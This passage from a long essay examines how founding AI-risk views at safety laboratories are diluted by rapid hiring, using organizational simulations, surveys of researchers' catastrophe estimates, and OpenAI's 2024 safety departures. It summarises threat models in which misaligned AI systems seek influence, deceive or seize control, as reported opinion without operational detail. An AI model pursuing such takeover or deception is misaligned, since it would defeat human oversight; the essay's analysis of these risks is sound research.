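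A laboratory that wants to keep its founding view can screen recruits more carefully or try harder to persuade them. Screening helps more under yearly doubling, where raising s from 30% to 40% lifts the long-run share from 40% to 48%, while raising c from 20% to 30% lifts it only to 44%. Under 10% growth, persuasion helps slightly more, giving a long-run share of 70% against 68% for screening. Screening for belief also shrinks the pool of engineers just when the laboratory needs many of them.

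Two of the model's assumptions favor the founders' view. The first is that the rate of persuasion is constant, although a newcomer surrounded by believers is probably easier to persuade than one who rarely meets any. If the rate is instead proportional to the share of holders, starting at 20% when that share is 90%, the long-run figures fall to 34% under doubling and 55% under 10% growth. The second is that holders never give up the view. If c stays at 20% but a tenth of the remaining holders give it up each year, whether through updating or conforming to their new colleagues, the figures are 37% under doubling and 51% under 10% growth.

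Selective exit adds to the decline. Suppose that in the second year, with no persuasion, holders leave at a rate of 40% and everyone else at 10%. If the laboratory still doubles by hiring more replacements, the share at the end of that year is 36% instead of 42%. Losing two-fifths of the holders lowers the share by only six percentage points because hiring already accounts for most of the decline. A fall in the recruits' share from 30% to 19% would produce the same 36% without any unusual departures. An outsider who knew only the annual shares could not tell whether a laboratory had driven out its founding staff or changed its recruiting.

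### Why growth strengthened a culture in one simulation

J. Richard Harrison and Glenn Carroll simulated a similar process in *Keeping the Faith* (1991). They gave each member of an organization a level of enculturation, meaning how far that person had adopted its culture, and tracked the average. Takahashi (髙橋, 2021) summarized the simulation and then rebuilt it in *組織文化の組織内浸透に影響を与える要因*.

The 1991 version had rules for hiring, socialization and turnover. Growth and turnover determined how many people joined in each period, and the organization's selectivity determined how enculturated recruits were on arrival and how much they varied. Training by management and the influence of colleagues then pulled members towards the culture, while its hold on them weakened over time. Poorly enculturated members were more likely to quit or lose their jobs, and others left for unrelated reasons such as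 a better offer.

Enculturation rose when the organization chose recruits more carefully or managers put more effort into socialization. Surprisingly, faster growth led to a high, stable level of enculturation, and higher turnover made almost no difference. Taken at face value, these findings imply that a laboratory can expand quickly without endangering its founding culture.

髙橋 objects that growth had no effect on selectivity in the 1991 simulation, so an organization that needed ten times as many recruits could be just as particular about them. The rebuilt version simulates individual applicants, recruiters and employees who meet one another. Recruiters prefer applicants who already fit the culture, but they accept weaker fits when the organization is growing quickly or has many vacancies. Average enculturation fell by about 2 points on a 100-point scale when growth went from low to medium,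 and by about 2 more from medium to high. The paper acknowledges that this reversal is close to self-evident given the new hiring rule. The runs confirm only that socialization and departures did not cancel out the effect of that rule.

The share model can reconcile the two results. Growth makes an organization more like its recruits, so it strengthens the culture if they fit better than the existing staff and weakens it if they fit worse. A young company that first hired whoever was available might well improve its fit by growing. But the founders of an AI safety organization chose one another because they shared an unusual belief, so a smaller share of nearly any large group of recruits will hold it.

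Turnover also had a different effect in the rebuilt simulation. Raising it from low to medium increased average enculturation by about 3.5 points, and raising it from medium to high added about 2 more, because the members who left tended to be poor fits and their replacements had passed through recruitment. If believers are the ones resigning, as in selective exit, the same turnover lowers the average.

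The rebuilt simulation also suggests that moderate socialization achieves little. Raising management's effort from low to medium added about 2 points of enculturation, while going from medium to high added about 7. Effort below a certain level only offsets decay, but beyond that level enough employees are well enculturated to influence one another, which raises enculturation further. A few induction talks about the founding threat model might therefore have almost no lasting effect at a laboratory where newcomers mostly meet other newcomers.

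One assumption in 髙橋's version favours persistence. When two employees meet, the less enculturated one may move towards the other, but the meeting never makes the more enculturated one less so. A veteran who works with hundreds of sceptical engineers is therefore at no risk of being persuaded by any of them, which is hard to believe when intelligent people dispute the threat model.

In *Culture and Demography in Organizations* (2021), Harrison and Carroll extended their approach to organizational decline, top management teams, terrorist organizations and mergers, among other subjects. They conclude that entry, exit and growth are central to how a culture survives, and that studying socialization alone misses some of the more surprising effects. In simulations of mergers, growth hindered the integration of the two cultures and shrinkage helped it. The direction of growth's effect therefore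 depends on the setting as well as on the hiring rule.

None of these simulations measures a real organization, and 髙橋 notes that the values in the rebuilt version do not correspond to one. They are most useful for finding out which assumptions a conclusion depends on. They also treat culture as a single quantity, but a new engineer could quickly pick up a laboratory's vocabulary, working hours and habits of argument and still think its fear of losing control of AI is misplaced.

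### Why organizations might grow more alike

The psychologist Benjamin Schneider argued in 1987 that organizations become more homogeneous over time, which seems to conflict with the dilution of founding views. *The People Make the Place Complicated* (Jackson and Chung, 2008) quotes his premise that "the attributes of people" are "the fundamental determinants of organizational behavior". He described a cycle of attraction, selection and attrition, in which people apply to organizations that seem to suit them, are chosen if they resemble existing members, and leave if they don't fit. Schneider predicted that as the range of personalities and values narrowed, the organization would eventually become ingrown and resistant to change.

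In the share model, attraction and selection raise s, and attrition makes non-holders leave faster than holders. Suppose there is no persuasion, 30% of recruits hold the view, and each year 30% of non-holders leave but only 10% of holders do. If the organization grows 10% a year, the long-run share of holders rises from 30% to 46%. If it doubles every year, the share reaches only 34%, because new non-holders arrive much faster than existing ones leave. Attrition can therefore preserve a founding view in a stable organization, but it has little effect in one that is growing rapidly.

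The cycle can also displace the founders' views. Applicants respond to what an organization appears to be now, and interviewers tend to favour people like themselves. Once most interviewers at a laboratory are engineers who came for the technical work, the cycle can select for people like them and make the remaining holders of the founding view the misfits. Schneider's account is therefore consistent with the founding view becoming diluted and staff then converging on a different one.

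Evidence for the separate stages is mixed. *Do People Make the Place?* tested the attraction stage with subjects who received job offers from two organizations and accepted one. The two groups differed in their need for achievement but in none of the other psychological needs measured, which gave the theory only weak support. *Reframing Turnover/Personality Research in the Context of the Attraction-Selection-Attrition Hypothesis* compared personality scores with departures from an organization and found no relationship between similarity and attrition. Both papers studied needs or personality, and people may sort themselves more strongly by an explicit belief, especially one that a laboratory advertises as its reason to exist.

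Managers can also use attrition deliberately. Stanford GSB (2006) reports Carroll's finding that, after a merger, managers can effectively build a uniform organization by making it clear to employees that they do not fit in, so that they quit. He warned that the finding rests on specific assumptions in a theoretical model and that other methods might be more attractive. A safety laboratory that used this method would also risk driving out people who had noticed that the founders were wrong.

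### When newcomers correct a shared mistake

If the founding threat model is partly wrong, a staff that unanimously holds it will find the mistake hard to discover, so a fall in the share who hold it may not be a loss. The organization theorist James March formalized this argument in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (1991), which simulated an organization whose official beliefs and members' beliefs influence each other.

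The simulated world consists of 30 facts, each either +1 or −1. Fifty members start with a random belief, or no opinion, about each fact, so on average they know nothing. The organization has a "code", its body of received truth, which starts neutral on everything. In each period, members adopt the code's position wherever it differs from theirs, with probability p1, which March calls the rate of socialization. The code in turn moves towards the majority view among members who are right about more facts than it is, at a rate that depends on a second parameter, p2, and on the size of the majority.

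Eventually the members and the code agree on everything, after which no beliefs change and any remaining errors are permanent. Fast socialization makes this happen sooner, and new members give up their own beliefs before the code can learn from the correct ones. March found that the organization ended up with the most knowledge when the code learned quickly from members who were slow to adopt its beliefs. At the same average rate of socialization, a mix of fast and slow learners also did better than a group that all learned at one rate. The slow learners contributed more to the improvement, while the fast learners gained more knowledge from it.

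March then let members leave at random and replaced them with recruits whose beliefs were again random. The recruits knew less on average than the people they replaced. Even so, when socialization was fast, moderate turnover improved the code because some recruits happened to be right where the organization was wrong. As March puts it, "The gains come from their diversity." When socialization was slow, turnover made the code worse because members left before the organization had used what they knew.

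Turnover mattered most when the world was changing. When each fact had a 2% chance of reversing in each period, an organization with no turnover learned at first, but its beliefs eventually became no better than chance. One that replaced about a tenth of its members each period kept a moderate level of knowledge. This result is probably the most relevant to these laboratories, because AI has changed a good deal since most of them began. A threat model based on the AI systems that existed when a laboratory was founded might be wrong about which methods will produce dangerous systems, and a recruit who has recently trained large models might notice. *Exploration and Exploitation Revisited*, a later extension of the simulation, also found that a low level of turnover helps and offsets the harm done by strong socialization.

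The argument supports some dilution, but not necessarily as much as rapid growth brings. The organization in March's model always has 50 members, and the turnover that helps it is modest. A laboratory in which more than half of the staff joined within the past year is well outside that range. March's recruits also have independent beliefs, so their errors differ. Engineers from the same university departments and companies may share assumptions, so hiring many of them could replace one shared error with another. March notes that turnover would be much less useful if the organization chose recruits who already agreed with its code.

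March's argument does not always favour newcomers. When 90% of staff hold the founding view, sceptical recruits supply the diversity, so a manager who accepted his reasoning would hire them. Once only 30% hold that view and the official position has shifted, the veterans who refuse to change their minds are the slow learners, and the same manager would protect them.

### Learning about events that have not happened

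March's code learns only from members who are closer to the truth than it is, so an organization needs some way to identify them. In an ordinary business, sales, product failures and customer complaints provide an imperfect way to do this. Critics of the case for dilution can reply that a laboratory has no comparable record for a catastrophe that has never happened, so it cannot promote people for having been right about it. If the catastrophe occurs, it may be too late to learn from those people.

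A few years without a catastrophe are weak evidence that the risk is low, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose one employee puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 2%, and another puts it at 0.1%. The probability of ten years without a catastrophe is about 82% on the first view and 99% on the second. Someone who began by thinking the two views equally likely should now give the first a probability of about 45%, down only slightly from 50%. Yet people in the laboratory may think the second employee has been proved right, after a decade in which the feared event never came and every delay cost money.

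March gives a reason to expect such a bias. He argues that organizations learn faster from activities whose results are certain, quick and close at hand, and so tend to favour them over those with distant and uncertain returns. In an AI company, a successful product produces revenue within months, whereas research to prevent a future loss of control may never yield a visible success. An organization that learns from whoever has recently been proved right will therefore learn mostly from its product teams, even on subjects where their record is no guide.

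The strength of this reply depends on whether smaller events provide useful feedback about larger ones, which is disputed. Researchers can run experiments on current models, study minor failures and check whether a predicted behaviour appears, so people who hold the founding view may have reason to revise it long before any catastrophe. But anyone who expects a dangerous system to behave well when tested will give less weight to a reassuring result, and a sceptic may object that this protects the theory from refutation.

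Evidence about misuse is easier to get than evidence about loss of control. A company can see how often people ask its models for help with weapons, and experts can test whether the answers would help a novice. Newcomers with relevant experience could therefore correct an exaggerated or understated fear of misuse more reliably than a similar error about losing control. The case for welcoming dilution is stronger for a threat model's predictions about the next year or two than for its claims about systems nobody has built.

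### What a headcount share leaves out

The share model counts everyone equally, but people in a company don't have equal influence. In a hypothetical laboratory of 400 people, 120 (30%) hold the founding view. Ten senior managers have half of the influence over whether to release a model, and the other 390 employees divide the rest equally. The 120 holders have 54% of the influence if eight of the ten managers are among them, and 15% if none are.

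Growth can help people who share the founders' views reach senior positions. Early employees have had more time to rise, and a company that expands from 40 people to 400 creates many management jobs for them. If a few of these senior people resigned, the founders' views could lose this advantage even though the share of all staff who hold them would barely change.

Control of resources gives people influence regardless of rank. A respected scientist with no budget can publish a warning but cannot test it on a large model, while a junior manager who allocates computing power can quietly decide which safety projects go ahead. Staff who write release criteria or choose the measures that determine bonuses also influence many decisions without taking part in each one. Counting believers does not capture this influence, so displacement can occur with no change in f.

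The people who hold the view may also be concentrated in one team, which the average doesn't show. In the same laboratory, 72 of them might belong to an 80-person safety team and 48 to the other 320 employees, so that 90% of the safety team holds the view and 15% of everyone else does. A recruit to the product side would seldom meet anyone who holds it, so the effective rate of persuasion there could be close to zero however convincing the safety team is. Carroll and Harrison's *The dynamics of cultural influence networks* simulates a group in which members' influence on each other changes with their cultural similarity. If people listen less to colleagues who seem unlike them, separation and disagreement will reinforce each other.

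Separation may still help the founding view survive, because members of a close-knit team mostly hear from people who share it. In March's terms they are slow learners, and their resistance to the rest of the organization preserves a view it might later need. They can correct the organization's mistakes only if the people who decide on releases hear from them and have some reason to listen.

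## Surveys of what safety researchers and other AI researchers believe

In the share model, s is the share of recruits who already hold the founding threat model when they join. The example of the invented laboratory used 30%. Surveys of AI researchers support values from about 3% to about 50%, depending on what counts as holding the threat model. Safety researchers tend to give higher probabilities of catastrophe than other AI researchers, but estimates vary more within each group than between the two. The two groups also tend to have different dangers in mind.

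### The growth of the field

A public count from September 2025 found about 600 full-time-equivalent staff in technical AI safety and another 500 in policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. The same author's figures for 2022 were 300 and 100. If the two counts are comparable, at least half of the technical staff in 2025 had entered the field in the previous three years.

The author found organizations through web searches and an AI research tool, noted when each began, and estimated its staff size from its website. Fitted curves show the number of technical organizations growing by 24% a year and their total staff by 21%. However, the list has only one staff figure per organization, so the staff curve appears to rise mainly when a new organization opens. It would miss most of the hiring at older organizations, which is where dilution happens.

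The count, which does not measure what staff believe, lists 40 technical safety staff at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI, together about 13% of the total. Readers objected that it omits academics who work on safety without using the label, and probably dozens of smaller organizations. It also includes some people who mostly do other work. An employee of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which is listed with 25 staff, thought perhaps a quarter of them did work relevant to governing advanced AI.

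### How likely they think a catastrophe is

In May 2021 Rob Bensinger, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term risks from AI, and 44 (38%) replied. He first asked how likely it was that the overall value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been" because humanity had done too little technical safety research. He then asked how likely this was to happen because AI systems had not done what the people deploying them intended, which is closer to the loss-of-control threat model. The median answers were 20% and 30% respectively, but individual answers ranged from about 1% to about 99%.

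The discussion under Bensinger's *Existential risk from AI survey results* (2021) breaks down answers to the second question by employer. The median was 70% at MIRI and 26% at OpenAI. Both groups were tiny, with only five people saying they worked at MIRI. Of the 44 respondents, 17 named no employer and none named DeepMind. Still, a gap that large suggests that safety researchers were never a single population with one founding view.

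In 2017, Bensinger had predicted that at least 80% of the safety researchers at five leading organizations would put the chance of a permanent, drastic loss from unsolved technical problems above 10%. In the survey, 11 of the 19 eligible respondents (58%) did so on the first question. He thought part of the shortfall reflected changes in the field since 2017, but nobody had measured the 2017 figure, so his prediction may have been too high when he made it.

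Clarke, Carlier and Schuett surveyed an overlapping population in August 2020. They wrote to 135 researchers at safety and governance organizations and received 75 replies (56%). In the discussion of Bensinger's results, one of the team reported that the median probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI, at any time, was 10%, and the mean 23%. These figures were lower than Bensinger's, although the team's definition included misuse, which should have made them higher.

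The answer format may explain part of the difference. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett offered 14 options below 10% and two above 90%, which could have made low answers seem normal, whereas Bensinger let respondents give any number. Among respondents who named an employer, one of the 43 in the earlier survey worked at MIRI, compared with five of the 27 in Bensinger's. Respondents who knew that Bensinger was worried about AI may also have adjusted their answers.

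Nobody seems to have repeated his comparison of employers since. The closest recent equivalent is from February 2026, when attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field, estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The median was 25% among the 59 who let the organizers publish their answers. One critic objected that the organizers had chosen attendees partly for sharing a particular set of ideas.

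The main evidence on what other AI researchers believe is a survey that the research group AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 and describes in its *FAQ*. The latest results came out in September 2026, although the answers date from December 2024. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian business site Portfolio, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. It received 2,052 replies, about 10%, and analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake.

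In the main question, respondents estimate the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" (2023 wording, reproduced in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026). Between 2023 and 2024, the median answer rose from 5% to 10%, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. Because people tend to answer in round numbers, a fairly small shift in opinion can move the median from 5% to 10%.

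| Who answered | When | People in the survey | Outcome | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and governance researchers | August 2020 | 75 | Existential catastrophe due to AI | 10% | 23% |
| People working on long-term AI risk | May 2021 | 44 | Drastic loss of future value because AI systems do not do what their deployers intend | 30% | 40% |
| Published AI researchers | Autumn 2023 | 2,778 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% |
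| Published AI researchers | December 2024 | 1,580 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | 10% | 18.3% |
| Summit attendees | February 2026 | 59 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% | 34% |

The mainstream median for 2024 equals the safety researchers' median for 2020. The two surveys differ too much to conclude that the groups now agree, but the figures are evidence against the idea that an engineer from ordinary machine learning will usually dismiss the danger. Portfolio reports that 51% of the 2024 respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, across three versions of the question. This is not directly comparable to the 58% of Bensinger's safety researchers who gave more than 10%, because 10% is a common answer and only the 2024 figure includes people who gave it.

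Mainstream researchers also disagree widely about the chance of catastrophe. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, the writer Richard Hanania gives quartiles of 1%, 10% and 25% for a December 2024 survey that appears to be the same one. About a quarter of respondents therefore put the chance at 1% or lower, and another quarter put it at 25% or higher.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that some researchers suspect the group's funding influenced how it framed the questions behind these numbers. Part of that funding came from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that treats AI as one of its main concerns. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replies that at least one survey ought to ask about existential risk. The low response rate may be a bigger problem. People who worry about AI have a reason to answer, as do people who are tired of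 hearing about it, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

### Which kind of catastrophe they expect

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett were mainly interested in how a catastrophe might happen. They asked respondents to suppose that AI had caused one and give a probability for each of five scenarios, with a sixth option for anything else. In the best known, from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, a single hostile system quickly becomes able to dominate the world. In another, training accidentally produces many systems that seek influence, and people lose control to them. In a third, AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of the ones people care about. The other two are war and deliberate misuse.

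The median for each of the five scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other scenarios" was 20%. Every scenario received 70% or more from at least one respondent. The median respondent gave a total of 50% to the three scenarios in which AI systems have the wrong goals, so even specialists attributed only about half of the danger to loss of control.

Of the respondents, 69% said they had lowered their probability for the *Superintelligence* scenario since their first year in the field. This is the most direct evidence of updating in any of these surveys, because respondents reported changes in their own views, which hiring could not have produced. However, it relies on memory and leaves out anyone who had quit the field. Some respondents may also have lowered their probability only because they had come to think that a different disaster would happen first.

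FAR.AI's *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) gives some of the reasoning behind such differences. It draws on interviews with 17 safety experts, held between March 2023 and February 2024, in which the interviewer found more opposition to the standard view than expected. Seven experts accepted to some degree that an AI system with the wrong goals might seize control, and two explicitly rejected the idea. The other eight did not necessarily disagree, since not every interview covered every topic.

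Alex Turner argued that language models had turned out to be good at understanding what people meant. A user can ask a model for a short program in a few words and usually get what they had in mind, whereas earlier accounts had imagined an AI that would follow the letter of a request and defeat its purpose. Turner still thought a takeover was possible if a person ordered one. Nora Belrose put the chance of an AI takeover at about 1% and was more concerned about permanent, extreme inequality, at about 5%. Gillian Hadfield feared that AI systems unable to follow social and legal rules would destroy trust in banks, courts and other institutions.

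The interviewer chose people partly for their diversity of opinion, so the proportions are weak evidence about the field as a whole. No one from MIRI took part, which left out the group most likely to defend the standard view. The interviews also predate most of the evidence from systems that act on their own for hours, and several of the 17 interviewees may have changed their minds since.

Mainstream researchers spread their concern much more widely. In the 2024 survey, according to Portfolio, 83% thought that AI's help in spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 77% said the same of large-scale manipulation of public opinion. Around 70% were this worried about dangerous groups gaining powerful tools such as engineered viruses, and 46% about a powerful AI system with badly set goals. In a separate study that asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question,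 only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. The results are compatible, because someone can put the chance of a catastrophe at 10% and still worry more about problems that have already arrived.

Unfamiliarity with the arguments may explain some of this. Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning, including safety researchers, academics and industry staff. "P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. According to Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026), a secondhand account, only 21% of respondents had heard of instrumental convergence, the argument that very different goals lead to some of the same intermediate aims, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources. It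 is the main reason to expect that a system with the wrong goals would resist control. Since the sample included safety researchers, the figure for everyone else was presumably lower.

Intelligibberish also reports that respondents fell into two groups, those who saw AI as a "controllable tool" and those who saw it as an "uncontrollable agent", and that the more worried respondents knew more safety theory. If learning the theory causes the worry, a laboratory could restore its founding view by teaching newcomers, which would raise c in the share model. But people who are already worried are also more likely to read about the subject, in which case teaching would achieve less. A survey cannot distinguish between these explanations if it questions people only once.

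Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes a small October 2026 survey in which the news site Cybernews polled 103 published researchers. About 64% found it at least somewhat plausible that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, but most respondents thought the main dangers lay in how people might use AI and in its effects on society.

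### Which work they think would help

People who expect the same catastrophe can recommend incompatible ways of preventing it. In *Big Picture AI Safety*, the most popular research direction was mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out how a neural network computes its answers. Six people favoured it and two opposed it. Evan Hubinger thought it essential because he considered deception the main danger and saw no other reliable way to rule it out. Four people preferred black-box evaluations, which test a model's behaviour without looking inside it.

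On policy, seven wanted regulation and two were unenthusiastic about it. Three wanted to slow AI development, but Turner opposed a pause because he considered the threat models behind it baseless. Belrose wanted more powerful models to be open for anyone to use and modify because she feared concentrated power more than misuse. Someone whose threat model is misuse would expect this to increase the danger.

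The summit attendees of February 2026 were among the most worried people in any of these surveys, but when they chose up to three fields that most needed significantly more resources, only 15% included technical safety research, which came tenth of 14. Forty-three of the 59 wanted more effort on the danger of people using AI to seize power. They leaned slightly towards less effort on takeover by AI systems themselves, with an average of −0.14 on a scale from −2 to +2. Attendees who expected human-level AI after 2032 accounted for almost all of this lean. The question was about changes from current spending, so a vote for less effort could mean that the attendee thought the problem already received enough attention.

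According to Portfolio, 72% of mainstream researchers in the 2024 survey supported more safety research. They split almost evenly over which pace of development made them most optimistic, with 34% choosing a faster pace, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one.

A recruit can agree with a laboratory's founders about the probability of catastrophe but disagree about its cause or remedy. Suppose the founders and a job candidate both put the chance of disaster at 20%, but the founders feared losing control of AI and the candidate expects engineered viruses. An interviewer who asks only whether the candidate takes catastrophic risk seriously will miss this difference.

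### Who applies for safety jobs

The value of s varies widely depending on which survey question is used to define a holder. It would be 51% if holders are those who give catastrophe a probability of at least 10%, 46% if they are those seriously concerned about a powerful system with badly set goals, and 3% if they are those who name existential risk first. In the share model with yearly doubling and 20% persuasion, the long-run share would be 58% if s is 51% and 17% if s is 3%.

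These figures describe researchers in general, and people who apply to a safety team are not a random sample of them. A public discussion of AI risk at Harvard University suggests how strong self-selection can be. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the audience's mean estimate before the discussion was 50.5% on a question adapted from the 2023 survey, about three times the researchers' mean. Most of the audience had presumably come because the subject already concerned them, but they were not all AI researchers, and two eventful years separated the surveys.

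Safety organizations also filter the people they hire. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a field in which a small circle of donors pays for much of the training and research, and colleagues, friends and partners often work in the same few buildings. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who recruited for his own team, found it much easier to take on someone he already knew than to vet a stranger. In interviews about safety hiring, five people on the employers' side described screening for values by asking candidates about events they had attended, programmes they had completed and vocabulary they knew. Such questions favour people who have spent time in the community, but a candidate can learn the vocabulary without accepting the arguments behind it.

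Working in AI safety is probably weaker evidence of a person's beliefs now that the field is more popular. Until recently most academics regarded research on existential risk as "very fringe", in the words of the AI professor David Krueger, so joining the field meant a professional sacrifice that mainly believers would accept. Transformer reports that applications to MATS, a leading training programme for safety researchers, have risen about twentyfold in three years. Some of the new applicants will be as convinced of the risk as the early ones, but others may just want a good job in a fashionable area of AI.

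The bias could run in either direction among the engineers, lawyers and salespeople who make up most of a large AI company. Someone who thinks advanced AI is both close and dangerous might join a leading laboratory to influence it, or refuse to work there at all. The mainstream surveys don't help much, because the researchers who ran the 2024 edition think it probably under-represents staff at these companies, which now publish less at the venues it sampled from.

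### The missing comparison by year of joining

Measuring dilution would require comparing the views of one organization's staff by when they joined. None of these surveys does this, and no public survey appears to. Bensinger recorded respondents' employers but not when they joined, and Clarke, Carlier and Schuett asked people how their views had changed but published no results by employer. Some members of Google DeepMind's safety team have published their own ratings of arguments for catastrophe, but these cover only one team at one time.

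AI Watch, a public database of people in the field, lists start and end years for thousands of positions but doesn't record people's beliefs. It lists 931 positions that began in 2021 and only 32 that began in 2024, which suggests that its contributors have largely stopped updating it.

Former employees offer impressions instead. Jacob Coxon, who worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic before resigning in September 2026, wrote that many at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", whereas people at Anthropic understood them well but felt locked in a race, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. Coxon worked mainly on training models, had just left in protest, and did not say whether he meant veterans or newcomers.

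A short anonymous survey inside one company could do better by asking employees when they joined, how high they think the risk is now, which route to catastrophe they think is most likely, and what they believed when they joined. The last answer would help distinguish dilution by new hires from existing staff changing their minds. Asking former employees the same questions would help show whether people with certain views were more likely to leave.

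## OpenAI and the safety staff who left in 2024

No survey of OpenAI's staff is available, so the best evidence about their views comes from people who left. By one former employee's count, the company lost nearly half of its researchers on the long-term dangers of advanced AI during 2024, and several of them publicly explained why they left. Most of the criticism was that safety work had lost computing power and influence over decisions, which is displacement. Rapid hiring was also diluting the safety staff. But in 2026 OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models and shelved a new one on safety grounds, so it did not simply drop its founding concern.

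### A loose set of founding fears

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research company. Fortune (2015) listed Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Reid Hoffman, Peter Thiel and Jessica Livingston among its donors, with $1 billion in total funding. Ilya Sutskever became research director and Greg Brockman chief technology officer. OpenAI (2015) argued that researchers with no financial obligations could concentrate on benefiting humanity. According to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024), the founders feared that AI could escape human control and trusted a nonprofit to build it more than they trusted Google, which then led the field.

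The announcement was vague about the danger. The Next Web's *OpenAI is a 1 billion nonprofit dedicated to artificial intelligence research* quotes its main sentence on the subject, which warned of the damage human-level AI could do "if built or used incorrectly". That phrase covers both of the common threat models, that a badly built system might escape control and that a well-built one might be used for a bad purpose. The founders also wanted many people to have AI. The Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with risks from technology, posted a copy of the announcement (Conn, 2015, *OpenAI Announced*) that says AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". On OpenAI's own site, the phrase now ends at "as possible". It is unclear who changed the wording, or why.

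In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to avoid uses of AI that harm humanity or concentrate power unduly. It also worried that the last stage of developing artificial general intelligence (AGI) would become a race with no time for precautions. To prevent this, it promised that if another project with similar values and a concern for safety came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing and help it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. The Charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work.

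The Charter also committed OpenAI to staying at the leading edge of AI capabilities, on the grounds that policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. Staff could therefore cite it to support either slowing down or pressing ahead. In testimony to Congress in April 2018, Clark (2018) described safety as one of several activities at OpenAI, alongside new algorithms, research tools, policy work and a system that beat human champions at the video game Dota 2. OpenAI was never devoted to safety alone, and any later decline in its safety work has to be judged against that starting point.

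OpenAI's founders probably never shared one threat model. According to EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026), Altman said in November 2026 that he and Brockman agreed it would be a "terrible idea" to give AI control, but that they differed on the risks and safeguards. Their views may have diverged in the eleven years after the founding, but the early documents describe at least four separate fears: loss of control, misuse, concentrated power and a careless race. Some of these fears have lasted better than others.

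### Four possible sensitive periods

OpenAI created a for-profit arm in 2019 to raise money from investors, and capped their returns. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* explains that unlimited returns might tempt the company to deploy something catastrophically dangerous. The cap built the founders' worry about commercial motives into the company's financial structure, while the company took on investors who expected a profit.

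The release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 turned OpenAI from a research laboratory into a product business. Its leaders had also come to believe that the safest approach was to release the technology widely and early, so that people could get used to it and find its flaws. OpenAI calls this iterative deployment. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, traces it to the company's hesitation over releasing GPT-2, an early language model. In retrospect, he calls that hesitation "a misplaced worry".

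This looks like a founder updating on evidence, although the evidence was narrow. GPT-2 was weak by later standards, and we can infer little from its harmlessness about systems that can act on their own for hours.

In November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* summarizes reports that the directors thought he had misled them, most notably by leading one director to believe that another, Tasha McCauley, wanted Helen Toner removed from the board. Sutskever reportedly compiled 20 examples of times he believed Altman had misled executives. About 95% of the staff signed a letter demanding that the board resign and bring Altman back, and he soon returned. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports that three directors focused on AGI safety lost their seats. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024, after an investigation concluded that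 his conduct "did not mandate removal".

The board's power to dismiss the chief executive was a concrete structure that might have preserved the founders' view after the people who held it had gone. The directors used that power once, and the staff defeated them. The staff's letter is a poor measure of what they believed about AI, because their jobs and shares were also at stake. But Transformer named eight people known for their safety concerns who had left by mid-May 2024, and four of them appear not to have signed, compared with one in twenty of all employees. The group is small, but the difference suggests that safety staff saw the crisis differently from their colleagues.

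The fourth transition was the restructuring that removed most of the business's nonprofit structure. News of the plan broke in September 2024, and OpenAI completed it in October 2025. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) connects the removal of the word "safely" from the mission statement to the restructuring. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) dates the deletion to 2024, when OpenAI cut the statement to one sentence about ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. But the mission sentence in the 2018 Charter is almost identical and also omits "safely", so the deletion is weaker evidence of a changed purpose than the headlines suggested.

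The missing promise to stop and assist is stronger evidence. Euronews (2026) compared the Charter with the principles that Altman published in April 2026 and found that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safety-conscious rival. In the new principles, Altman expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments and other developers to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". Unlike the Charter, they don't specify what would trigger this commitment or what OpenAI would have to give up.

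### Who left, and what they said

William Saunders resigned in February 2024 as a researcher on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on keeping AI systems under control once they became more capable than people. Ryan Lowe, another alignment researcher, left in March. In April OpenAI reportedly dismissed two more members of the Superalignment team, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. Cullen O'Keefe, who worked on policy, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance, left the same month. Some accounts date Kokotajlo's departure later in the year, perhaps because his best-known interview about it appeared in August.

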